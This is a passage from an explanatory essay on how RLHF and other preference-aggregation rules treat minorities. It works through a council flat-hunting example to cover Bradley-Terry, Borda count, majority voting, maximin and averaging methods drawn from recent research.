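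The categories hide some needs as well. One participant wanted the AI to "understand me when I have a difficult time explaining my needs". That might come from someone with a speech or cognitive disability, or from someone who gets flustered. The researchers filed it under helpfulness, friendship and love, along with a request for a "trauma-informed" system. Both could have a good deal to do with health, but neither is among the four answers counted there. (What an empty category implies statistically is a separate question.)

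### Asking for more than a choice

The simplest improvement is to ask annotators for their reasons. Arzberger and colleagues cite earlier crowdsourcing research in which writing down reasons also made annotators' judgments more reliable, because they had to think about them. They propose going further with situated annotation, which records the judgment, the value behind it and the situation in which the person made it. Developers would collect this from crowdworkers during training and from users afterwards, since some values only emerge once people use a system. This remains a research proposal, and they leave open how to represent a situation in a form a computer can use. The council would also have to ask residents for a lot of private information each time they rated a route.

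Conversation can bring out reasons that people wouldn't write down alone. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Experts on hateful speech first listed themes that mattered to each group. The researchers used these themes to generate sample conversations with a chatbot and picked ones that were neither harmless nor plainly toxic, to give participants something to discuss. Participants rated six to nine samples for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and explained their ratings, then talked for 90 minutes with a professional moderator. The researchers drew up rules for a chatbot from these discussions and compared them with three sets written by AI developers.

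Bergman and colleagues conclude that such discussions are valuable for drawing out views that people hold but haven't expressed. The method suits residents who share a circumstance. A wheelchair user who mentions waiting for a porter may remind someone else of the same thing, and together they may find a word for it, as the women who discussed Carmita Wood's case did. But the experts and researchers chose the STELA groups' topics, so a concern unrelated to harmful speech had little chance of coming up. The four recruitment criteria did not include disability, and everyone had to speak fluent English. At $150 per participant, a city could afford a few such groups but not one for every circumstance.

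Interviews by a language model are cheaper. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) used GPT-4 to interview a sample of 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that a chatbot might receive, such as a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, and said what the chatbot should consider. If participants began with a slogan, the interviewer asked about choices they had made and what had mattered in them. The result was a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to in such a choice and regards as part of living well. The researchers report that 97% of participants arrived at a card, including some who had started with "Abortion is murder".

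Participants then read stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. The resulting "moral graph" contained 85 values and 100 arrows. They ranked the values with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. A value scores highly if people judge it wiser than other values that score highly themselves, so it can rank first without being the most popular.

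This could help people with uncommon experience. A search of the interviews found 60 in which the participant had had an abortion or considered one, and the value these women most often expressed was "informed autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose towards the top of the PageRank list, even though nobody had labelled these women as experts. It slipped slightly under a simple vote count. The result is promising, but it concerns one value in one scenario, and that value came up in only 22% of the 60 interviews.

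The survey results were favourable too. About 89% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value had ended up in a fair place in the graph. The meaning of the arrows is less certain. Klingefjord and colleagues wrote their instructions so that each story would suggest a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a persuasive story might sway people. They also found that participants endorsed cards from other scenarios about as often as cards from their own (38.3% against 38.2%). They take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but it could equally mean that the cards had lost much of what was specific to the question.

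Groups can also write principles for a model. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a sample of the American public to propose and vote on such principles. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize some of the winning statements, such as "The AI should be fun", as too vague to guide a model. The Collective Intelligence Project's later *Community Models* project offers a framework that any group can use to shape an open-source model in a similar way. A group of wheelchair users could use it without first winning a national vote, but their principles would still need to be specific enough to guide the model.

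### Turning rich answers back into one score

Most of these methods produce text, but RLHF requires a numerical reward. Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but, as Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, reduced their judgments to a single reward. Suppose the council asks residents to mark routes out of ten for access and for pleasantness, then averages the two marks. A ramp beside a busy road gets 9 and 3, and a pretty path with steps gets 3 and 9, so both average 6. The residents' comments explain why the routes are different, but the reward model never receives those comments.

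Written rules can keep more of the detail, depending on how precise they are. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) objects to vague principles because judging an answer against them is itself a value judgment, which moves power from the public to whoever does the judging. A rater applying "Respect residents' dignity" has to decide whether a side door is undignified. "Never send a wheelchair user through a goods entrance" requires much less judgment, and a program can turn it into a reward, but it doesn't cover the porter's bell. The same paper warns against asking the public to vote on precise rules, because people's votes would mix what they want with their guesses about what a rule would do. A resident might oppose a rule favouring ramps only because she wrongly expects it to double her journey.

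Klingefjord and colleagues suggest two ways to train a model on a moral graph, neither of which they had tested. In one, a program identifies the context of each request and looks up the highest-ranked value for it. Annotators or a language model then rate how well each answer follows that value. Unlike ordinary comparisons, this would let the standard change with the context, such as when a user who wanted advice begins to panic. The other is to write an answer for each value and train a reward model to prefer the answers based on wiser values. Either way, the reward model receives a rating or a ranking without the interview that explains it. If nobody could rank two values against each other, the gap between them would also need a number before training could use it.

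Some detail is lost even earlier, because building a graph requires merging similar cards. This is how interviews with 500 people produced 85 values. If the tenant took part, her card might say that she looks for chances to be near the people she depends on. That is a fair description, but it would merge easily with the cards of people who want to live near their parents or their church. An assistant trained on the merged value might find her a flat near a cousin, even if the people she depends on live elsewhere.

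Developers can use written descriptions of values without converting them into scores. Klingefjord and colleagues also demonstrated a chatbot that looked up relevant values cards during a conversation and used their text to write its replies, with no extra training. The tenant could give the council's assistant similar help by typing that her sister lives two doors away. How much that sentence affected the assistant's reply would still depend on its earlier training, in which most raters may have preferred the cheaper flat.

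## What happens to a minority when preferences are combined?

Suppose the council has avoided every problem so far, so its raters include residents who need step-free access, they judge for themselves, and each click means what the council thinks it means. The council still has to combine many people's clicks into one score for each answer, and a group can lose most of its influence at this step.

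### A slight preference against a strong need

A resident asks the assistant which flats she could view this week, and doesn't mention how she gets about. Answer A lists the flats and describes the entrance to each building, including steps and lifts. Answer B is shorter and gives only addresses and rents. Of the council's raters, 80% slightly prefer B, because they can enter any building and would rather read less. The other 20% need A, because without it they may cross the city for a viewing and find six steps at the door that they can't climb.

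Let B be worth 1 and A worth 0 to each rater in the majority, and let A be worth 10 and B worth 0 to each rater in the minority. The average utilities are

$$\bar{u}(A) = 0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times 10 = 2.0, \qquad \bar{u}(B) = 0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.8$$

On average, then, A is much the better answer. But if each rater always picks her favourite, B gets 80% of the clicks, and the Bradley-Terry model puts B ahead by

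$$r(B) - r(A) = \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$$

Nobody made a mistake here. Adding more raters of the same kind would give the same result, because their clicks don't record how much an answer matters to them.

The claim that A is better assumes that one person's 10 and another person's 1 lie on the same scale, which can't be checked from the clicks. If A were worth only 1 to the minority, everyone would click as before, but the averages would be 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. With these group sizes, A comes out ahead only if the minority's need is more than four times as strong as the majority's preference. Some economists reject all such comparisons between people. Here the comparison seems safe enough, since a wasted trip across the city is surely more than four times as bad as an extra paragraph to read. Comparing one resident's wish for a garden with another's wish for a view would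 be much harder.

### What optimisation does with a small lead

How much B's lead matters depends on the penalty $\beta$ for drifting away from the starting model. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, training changes the odds of B from even to $4^{1/\beta}$ to one:

| Penalty $\beta$ | Share of B | Average utility, majority | Average utility, minority | Average utility, everyone |
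|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.50 | 5.00 | 1.40 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | over 99.999% | 1.00 | almost 0 | 0.80 |

In the last row, the odds are $4^{10}$, or just over a million to one. Training on the residents' preferences lowered their average utility from 1.4 to 0.8, because each member of the majority gained half a point while each member of the minority lost five points.

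Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". They show that with no penalty, a split of 51% to 49% is enough for a fully optimised system to give the majority's answer every time. They also prove that collapse can occur even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better ratings would not rule it out. Stopping training early preserves some variety, but the system is still moving towards the same skewed result.

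The starting model can make things worse. Suppose it was trained on ordinary property listings and already leaves out the entrances nine times in ten. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of B after training are $9 \times 4$, or 36 to one, and the access details appear in fewer than 3% of answers. A starting model that usually described entrances would likewise help the minority. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often gave over 99% of the probability to the dominant opinion. That is consistent with collapse, but it doesn't show how much came from the optimisation and how much from the text the models were trained on.

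Xiao and colleagues want the system's answers to match the split among people, so that an 80/20 division produces B 80% of the time. That seems right for questions of taste or opinion, but it does little for the flat-hunter, because a resident who needs to know about steps would find out only one time in five. In this example, an even starting model and a penalty of 1 already produce an exact match, but the minority still gets only 2 of a possible 10.

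### Why inconsistent choices carry so little of a strong need

Real raters don't always pick their favourite answer, and their inconsistency might help reveal a minority's strong needs. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that people waver between answers they value almost equally and rarely waver when they care a lot. If so, people with a strong need should choose more consistently.

It leaves a faint one. Suppose each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula with her own utilities. Someone in the majority picks B with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. Someone in the minority picks B about once in 22,000 comparisons. The pooled probability is

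$$P(B \text{ preferred to } A) \approx 0.8 \times 0.731 + 0.2 \times 0.00005 \approx 0.585$$

The fitted gap falls from 1.39 to 0.34, but B is still ahead. With $\beta = 0.1$ and an even start, B would appear about 97% of the time.

Changing the strength of the minority's need shows how little of it gets through:

| Worth of A to the minority | Average utility of A (B: 0.8) | Pooled choice of B |
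|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 63.9% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 60.9% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 58.6% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 58.5% |
| 100 | 20.0 | 58.5% |

A rater who already picks A almost every time can't pick it much more often when the stakes are higher, so the model treats an inconvenience and an emergency almost alike once their utilities exceed about 5.

B's lead shrank mainly because the majority chose inconsistently. If their preference for B fell below about 0.51 on this scale, they would pick it less than 62.5% of the time, and a determined minority of 20% would win. Inconsistency therefore protects people with strong needs only when almost everyone else is close to indifferent.

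### The voting rule inside the reward model

When there are only two answers, the fit favours whichever gets more clicks. With more than two, the result is less obvious. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. In its usual form, voters rank $m$ options, and each option gets $m-1$ points for a first place, $m-2$ for a second place, and so on down to zero. For comparisons, an equivalent score is the average probability that a random rater prefers an answer $y$ to each of the others:

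$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \text{ preferred to } z)$$

The proof is short in the version given by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this research. At the best fit, nudging any score up or down must bring no improvement. This happens only if the model predicts the right average success for each answer:

$$\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{z \neq y} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(z))}} = \text{Borda}(y)$$

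Raising $r(y)$ raises every term on the left, so the answer with the higher score must have the higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to Ernst Zermelo, who worked on it before Bradley and Terry.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, because a unanimous preference would otherwise push the gap between two answers' scores towards infinity. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that these conditions often don't hold in practice. Developers may show annotators long or controversial answers more often, and different groups of annotators may judge different pairs. The fitted scores may then follow no recognisable voting rule, so Borda count is best taken as a description of the general tendency.

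#### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical company whose chatbot helps American students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, which is federal aid for low-income students. Most customers, perhaps 80%, come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users get slightly better answers, but some low-income students never learn how they could afford college.

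Income is the hidden context here, as mobility is in the council's ratings. A student who has never heard of the grant could mention her family's income, but she has no reason to think it is relevant.

#### When the fit agrees with average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that preference learning does rank answers by average utility if the hidden context adds independent random variation from the same distribution to the utility of every answer. A rater's passing mood might come close to meeting this condition, but a need for step-free access doesn't, because it raises the value of answers that describe entrances and doesn't change the value of the others.

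They also prove that no method of learning from comparisons alone can always recover the ranking by average utility, however much data it has. The flat-hunting example shows why. The clicks were identical whether the minority valued A at 10 or at 1, but the better answer on average was A in one case and B in the other. A method that uses only the clicks must give the same ranking in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

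Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile among all the answers, ranked by her own preferences. Her best answer gets the top score whether it is slightly better than the rest or the only one she can use. But they don't conclude that average utility is always preferable, because it would also give more weight to people with the most extreme preferences, which they think could be quite dangerous. For example, a few residents might feel ten times as strongly as anyone else that the city should house no more disabled tenants.

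#### How Borda count can help a minority

According to Halpern and colleagues, Borda count favours a compromise that no group strongly objects to over an answer with narrower majority support. This could help a minority, but not when A and B are the only answers, because there is no compromise to choose.

We can extend the example with two more answers, leaving A out to keep the sums short. Answer C gives the short list and then asks whether the resident needs step-free access. The other is a rambling answer that buries the access details in long paragraphs. The majority ranks B first, C second and the rambling answer last. The minority ranks C first, the rambling answer second and B last. B beats each of the other two with probability 0.8, so its Borda count is 0.8. C beats B with probability 0.2 and the rambling answer with certainty, so its Borda count is 0.6, and B, the short list without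 the question, wins.

Now suppose the language model happened to write four versions of the rambling answer. B's count is still 0.8, but C's is

$$\frac{0.2 + 4 \times 1}{5} = 0.84$$

and C comes first, although 80% of raters prefer B to it. The minority is better off, and most of the majority probably wouldn't mind. But nobody's preferences changed. The outcome depended on how many times the model had paraphrased an answer that nobody liked best. Halpern and colleagues describe this sensitivity to near-copies, or "clones", as a natural hazard for language models, which readily produce the same content in many wordings.

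Voters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the majority pretended to like C even less than the rambling answers, C's count would drop to 0.2 and B would win again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid contractors who will never use the assistant probably have little reason to do so, unlike residents who know their ratings will shape it.

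#### What happens in a real reward model

There is some evidence that pooling judgments with different aims affects real reward models. HH-RLHF, Anthropic's early preference data, combines comparisons that raters made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, and the reward model's input doesn't include which aim the rater had. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on the whole, then tested them on "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, the one trained only on helpfulness in 52.4%, and the one trained on everything in 25.1%.

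With the helpfulness model as the baseline, pooling thus lost a little under half of the protection that the harmlessness ratings gave on their own. But the figures compare two sets of instructions of roughly equal size, not a large and a small group of people, so they don't measure what happens to a minority. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, a 2026 review, lists "minority erasure" among the failures to expect from Borda-like training, though this is an inference from voting theory.

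### Averaging people's weights

The council could work out what each resident cares about and average the results, instead of pooling clicks. Noothigattu and colleagues proposed this for the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They describe each option by a list of features and each person by a list of weights, one per feature. To get a person's score for an option, they multiply each feature by that person's weight for it and add up the results. Averaging everyone's weights gives one set for the car.

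*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how a minority fares under this method. It assumes two groups, each with members who agree with one another, and represents each group's weights as an arrow of length one. The angle between the arrows shows how much the groups differ. The angle is 90 degrees if the minority cares only about access details and the majority only about brevity, and wider if the majority also dislikes access details.

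Let $\alpha$ be the minority's share of the population and $\varphi$ the angle between the groups. The average arrow lies at an angle $\psi$ from the majority's, where

$$\tan \psi = \frac{\alpha \sin \varphi}{(1-\alpha) + \alpha \cos \varphi}$$

If the options vary evenly in all directions, the groups disagree about a fraction $\varphi/180°$ of all pairs, and the minority wins a fraction $\psi/\varphi$ of those disputes. For a minority of 20% this gives:

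| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 19.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 15.6% |
| 150° | 83% | 6.0% |

The minority wins less than its proportional share of disputes, and the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. The ranking depends only on the direction of the average arrow. The minority's arrow turns the average towards itself when the two groups' arrows point in similar directions, but mostly shortens it when they point in nearly opposite directions. The groups with the most unusual values therefore have more disputes and lose a larger share of them.

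Fixing every arrow at length one also removes differences in how much people care. At 90 degrees, the minority would win 76% of the disputes instead of 15.6% if its arrow were ten times as long. But letting lengths vary would bring back the problem of comparing one person's 10 with another's 1, and would reward anyone who exaggerated.

Even arrows of fixed length leave room for strategy. Feffer and colleagues prove that whatever the minority reports, the majority can report something that makes the average match its own true weights. Suppose the groups are at 90 degrees and the minority reports honestly. The majority claims a weight of about 0.97 on brevity and −0.25 on access details, as if it found them slightly annoying. The average weight on access details is then

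$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-0.25) = 0$$

and the minority's influence is gone. They call a pair of reports a pure-strategy equilibrium if neither group could do better by changing its own report. In every such equilibrium, the majority wins 100% of the disputes.

No equilibrium exists if the groups are almost exactly opposed and close enough in size, because each keeps wanting to change its report in response to the other. With a minority of 20%, this happens only at angles of about 165.5 degrees or more. An equilibrium therefore exists at both 90 and 150 degrees, and strategic voting would leave the minority with nothing in both cases.

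Feffer and colleagues argue informally that the majority doesn't need to coordinate if its members know the sizes of the groups and the direction of the average. Annotators seldom know either, so the strategic result is more worrying for a public consultation, where campaign groups can work out what to tell their supporters. The result for honest reports doesn't depend on such knowledge, but it assumes two groups, each perfectly uniform, whose members can state their weights directly. RLHF normally fits one model to everyone's choices without estimating separate weights for each person, so the percentages don't apply to RLHF.

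### The axioms that RLHF violates

Social choice theorists study how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, and they judge voting rules by axioms, which are properties a reasonable rule should have. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every voter prefers one answer to another, the final ranking places the preferred answer higher. Pairwise majority consistency requires the rule to return the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if such a ranking exists.

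Borda count satisfies Pareto optimality but violates pairwise majority consistency. In the earlier example of the four rambling answers, C came first although 80% of raters preferred B to every other answer.

Ge and colleagues then consider linear reward models, like the Moral Machine's, in which the same few weights determine every answer's score, so the answers can't be scored independently. They prove that the Bradley-Terry fit now violates both axioms, as do fits with a broad class of other loss functions, even when every voter supplies a complete ranking. In their example with six answers, every voter prefers one answer to a near-copy of it, but the fitted model ranks the near-copy higher.

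If each person's weights rank one answer above another, the average of those weights does too. A Bradley-Terry fit instead uses the weights that best predict everyone's choices together, and those may lie outside the range of the voters' own weights. The fitted model can then reverse a small preference that everyone shares, because doing so fits larger disagreements elsewhere better.

Ge and colleagues emphasise that their results are theoretical. Their proof also keeps the features fixed, whereas developers usually train a reward model's features along with its weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm whose rankings violate the two axioms less often than those from the linear Bradley-Terry fit, on both artificial and real data.

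These violations don't all hurt minorities. A reward model that contradicts a unanimous preference fails everyone. But a model that satisfied pairwise majority consistency would have to rank B first in the flat-hunting example, no matter how many answers the raters compared or how badly the minority needed a different one. Changing RLHF to meet this standard would make it follow the majority more closely.

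### Why RLHF works anyway

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses the way developers collect data to explain how RLHF can succeed despite violating such basic axioms. To save money, developers usually have only one person judge each pair of answers, so each comparison is unanimous because it contains a single vote. Under this assumption, the paper proves that the Bradley-Terry fit does satisfy pairwise majority consistency. The fit is also Condorcet consistent, which means that it ranks an answer first if that answer beats every other answer head to head.

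They call this success "largely incidental", because it depends on a tight budget. It is also weaker evidence about the population than it seems, because when one person judges each pair, the "majority" that the reward model follows is that person. The recorded majority prefers A if a wheelchair user happens to judge the flat-hunting answers, and probably B if anyone else does. The theorem guarantees only that the fit respects the recorded choices, which may differ from what most residents want. A reward model also learns from thousands of similar requests judged by different people, so it has to combine their preferences after all to predict their choices.

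When several raters compare each pair of answers, Xiao and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote on each pair and training on the winner. They prove that if raters have complete rankings and the reward model can give any score to any answer, this method satisfies Pareto optimality and all the majority axioms they consider. It amounts to Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems already reduce ratings to majority labels and treat dissenting ratings as noise.

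This would leave the council's minority worse off. In ordinary training, their 20% of the clicks kept B's lead down to 1.39. After a majority vote, the data contain only a preference for B, with no sign that one rater in five disagreed. Copeland's rule also removes the accidental protection that Borda count gave to the compromise. B wins all five of its votes against C and the rambling answers, so it comes first however many paraphrases the model writes.

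Xiao and colleagues are aware that majority axioms leave something out. They add a further requirement, which they call group preference matching. It divides people into groups that a Bradley-Terry model can describe, and asks the system to give each group's preferred mix of answers in proportion to the group's size. They prove that RLHF can fail to do this. (Whether other rules can do better by minorities is a separate subject.)

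### When is majority rule defensible?

The case for following the majority is strongest when raters are estimating the same fact. If 101 people independently judge whether a building has a lift, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Ge and colleagues note that fitting a model like Bradley-Terry's makes sense when each person's preference is a noisy estimate of a common truth, but not when people legitimately disagree because they have different values. Even for facts, the raters' errors must be largely independent for the majority to be this reliable, and people who have never needed a lift may all overlook that it stops on the first floor.

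Majority rule is also reasonable for matters of taste where little is at stake and different people win each time. A resident who finds the assistant too chatty may lose the vote on tone and win the next one on layout. Over many such questions, most people get their way more often than not. A resident who needs step-free access can't count on this, because the same people outvote her whenever the question involves stairs.

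Some decisions must also be the same for everyone, such as which language the assistant uses for its first greeting. Whatever the council picks will disappoint somebody, and counting each person equally is a fair way to decide. The council then doesn't have to judge whose disappointment is deeper, and nobody has a reason to exaggerate theirs.

The greeting affects everyone who votes on it, while the access details matter mainly to the people who need them. *Aggregation* calls a preference "private" if it concerns only one's own outcomes and "nosy" if it concerns what others receive. Nosy preferences can be respectable, such as not wanting anyone to receive instructions for building a bomb. But the 80% who prefer the shorter list only want less to read themselves, and don't object to a wheelchair user learning about the steps. Their votes are a good reason to give them short answers, but no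 reason to give her one. Their preference conflicts with hers only because the assistant doesn't know who is asking.

Majority rule sometimes looks worse than it is because people compare it with a perfect measure of utility, which nobody has. Even a perfect measure would not protect every minority. With a share $s$ of residents needing A, and everyone else preferring B by 1, average utility favours A only if the need is stronger than

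$$\frac{1-s}{s}$$

If a council chooses the answer with the highest average utility, a minority of 20% gets the answer it prefers only when its preference is more than 4 times as strong as the majority's. The threshold rises to 49 times for one resident in fifty and 99 times for one in a hundred. If only one resident in a hundred needed the access details, and that need was ten times as strong as the majority's preference for an answer without them, the council would leave them out even if it could read everyone's utilities exactly.

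## Can other ways of combining preferences protect minorities?

Ordinary RLHF gives everyone the short list of flats (answer B), although a fifth of the residents badly need the list that describes entrances (answer A). Researchers have proposed other ways of combining preferences, some of them meant to help minorities like this one.

No way of combining preferences can be ideal in every respect. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that one person dictates the outcome under any rule that turns every set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks two options only by how people rank those two. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known voting rules each put a different option first.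 Gârbacea notes that Arrow's conditions don't carry over directly to RLHF, which works with scores and probabilities, but concludes that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral.

In the flat-hunting example, B is worth 1 to each person in the majority and A is worth 10 to each person in the minority. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the main proposals have these effects:

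| Rule | Who gets A | Majority | Minority | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Nobody | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Highest average utility | Everybody | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Highest utility for the worst-off group | Everybody, one time in 11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Answers in proportion to opinion | Everybody, one time in 5 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.04 |
| A separate model for each group | The minority | 1 | 10 | 2.8 |
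| A fixed requirement to describe entrances | Everybody | 0 | 10 | 2.0 |

Several of these rules work only if the council knows which groups exist, who belongs to them, or how much they value each answer, and finding this out is usually the hard part.

### Averaging utility across types of people

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) want developers to maximise average utility, which RLHF fails to do. They group people into types with similar preferences, then average the types' scores for each answer, weighting each type by its size. Answer A then scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.8. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and the drift penalty is $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives A 77% of the time, compared with 20% under RLHF.

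Shirali and colleagues defend averaging on the grounds that choices depend only on differences between scores. If every answer were worth 5 points more to the majority, nobody's choices would change, and the average would still rank the answers in the same order. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' scores have this property. They consider equal weights for everyone the natural choice, but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more. If the council counted each wheelchair user ten times, and one person in a hundred used a wheelchair, wheelchair users would get the answer they prefer when their need was more than 9.9 times as strong as the majority's preference, instead of 99 times.

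But anonymous clicks don't reveal average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed this for simple cases, and Shirali and colleagues extended the result to any continuous model of how people choose. The council therefore has to record something about who clicked.

If the council records only that the same person made two comparisons, it can distinguish disagreement between people from inconsistency in one person's choices. Suppose everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula and about 42% of all judgments favour A. If residents were all alike, someone who judged the pair twice would pick A both times about 17% of the time. In the example, they do so 26% of the time, because a wheelchair user who picks A once will almost certainly pick it again. Shirali and colleagues use linked comparisons to estimate how much preferences vary, and then correct DPO so that it comes closer to the average.

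This correction is approximate. An exact method has one person of every type judge every pair and trains only on the pairs where they all agree. For example, on a panel of four residents from the majority and one wheelchair user who needs step-free access, all five pick A about 0.5% of the time and all five pick B about 0.001% of the time. When they agree, the odds in favor of A are therefore $e^{6}$, about 403 to one. Dividing the exponent by five gives 1.2, which is exactly the gap between the average utilities of 2.0 and 0.8. The strong need counts because the wheelchair user almost never picks B, while the others sometimes pick A.

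But the council would have to throw away more than 99% of its panels. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no direct loss function can both find the right policy and use the cases of disagreement. The method also relies on the majority being inconsistent. If they always picked B, as people with a mild but settled taste for short answers might, the panel would never agree. A more practical alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average the models' scores, and use the averages to relabel the data, although this takes more training and storage.

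The researchers tried the agreement method on a language model, using three simulated types of user who liked long, short or medium-length text. It raised the reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. This result is fairly weak evidence about people, because the simulated users judged each pair repeatedly until they agreed, which few human annotators would tolerate, and because a taste for long answers is much easier to learn than a need for step-free access.

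### Protecting the worst-off group

Averaging still sacrifices a small group if its need isn't strong enough. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, instead follow the egalitarian principle of making the worst-off as well off as possible. Their algorithm alternates between guessing which group each annotator belongs to and refitting a reward model for each group. They then train the assistant to maximise the lowest of the groups' average scores:

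$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,r_u(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r_u$ is the reward model for group $u$. Social choice theorists call this kind of rule "maximin".

This rule does little for the wheelchair users in the table. Each answer on its own is worth nothing to one of the groups, so the rule has to mix them. Giving A one time in 11 leaves both groups with an average value of 0.91. The wheelchair users get no more than this because the rule treats the majority as badly off too, since even its favourite answer is worth only 1 to it.

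Now suppose we count a wasted trip as −10 for the minority and a successful one as 0. Nobody's choices change, since the gap between the answers is still 10. But the minority is now the worst off whenever B appears, so the rule gives everyone A every time. Average utility favours A by 1.2 points on both scales.

This dependence on an arbitrary zero point is why Shirali and colleagues' theorem rules out maximin. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), whose *SharedRep-RLHF* builds on MaxMin-RLHF, acknowledge that comparisons determine each group's scores only up to a constant. They remove the ambiguity by assuming the scores are a linear function of fixed features. This assumption makes the calculation well defined but can't establish who is really worse off. The council would need other evidence for that, such as how many residents travelled to flats they couldn't enter.

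Maximin also needs a good reward model for the group that supplies the least data. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments, in which the majority prefers positive film reviews and the minority prefers concise ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share of the data fell, and came close to parity only when that share was at least about 20%. MaxMin-RLHF learns each group's preferences from that group's comparisons alone, and the error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a group that supplies 1% contributes 100, and its expected error is about 4.5 times that of a group that supplies 20%.

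SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's data to learn which features matter to people, and each group's own data only to learn how much weight that group gives each feature. Its reported win rate is up to 20% higher than MaxMin-RLHF's. The method should work best for a minority that cares about the same things as everyone else but in different proportions. If hardly anyone else's choices depend on steps, the system will learn little about steps from the shared data. The groups in the film review experiment were artificial, so real minorities might need more or less than 20% of the data.

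### Bounding the loss of average utility

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility the method achieves. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average, while one with a distortion of 4 can achieve as little as a quarter of it.

Some distortion is unavoidable, and the amount depends on how consistently people choose. Put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\kappa$ be the number that multiplies them in the Bradley-Terry formula. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

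$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

This is 1.08 when $\kappa$ is 1 and 5.0 when $\kappa$ is 10. With a high $\kappa$, people choose so consistently that their choices carry less information about how much they care.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum. This method looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat in head-to-head comparisons by users. When $\kappa$ is large, the distortion of RLHF is at least about twice as high. If training must keep the assistant close to the starting model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$ or have no limit, depending on how developers choose the pairs.

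That is a good reason to prefer Nash learning to RLHF, but it wouldn't help the wheelchair users. With only two answers, the unbeaten one is the majority's favourite, so Nash learning also gives everyone B. If we divide the utilities in the example by 10 to fit the scale, $\kappa$ is 10. B's average utility is 0.08 and the best possible average is 0.2, a ratio of 2.5, which is well within the guarantee of 5. So a method can have the best possible guarantee for average utility while a minority gets nothing.

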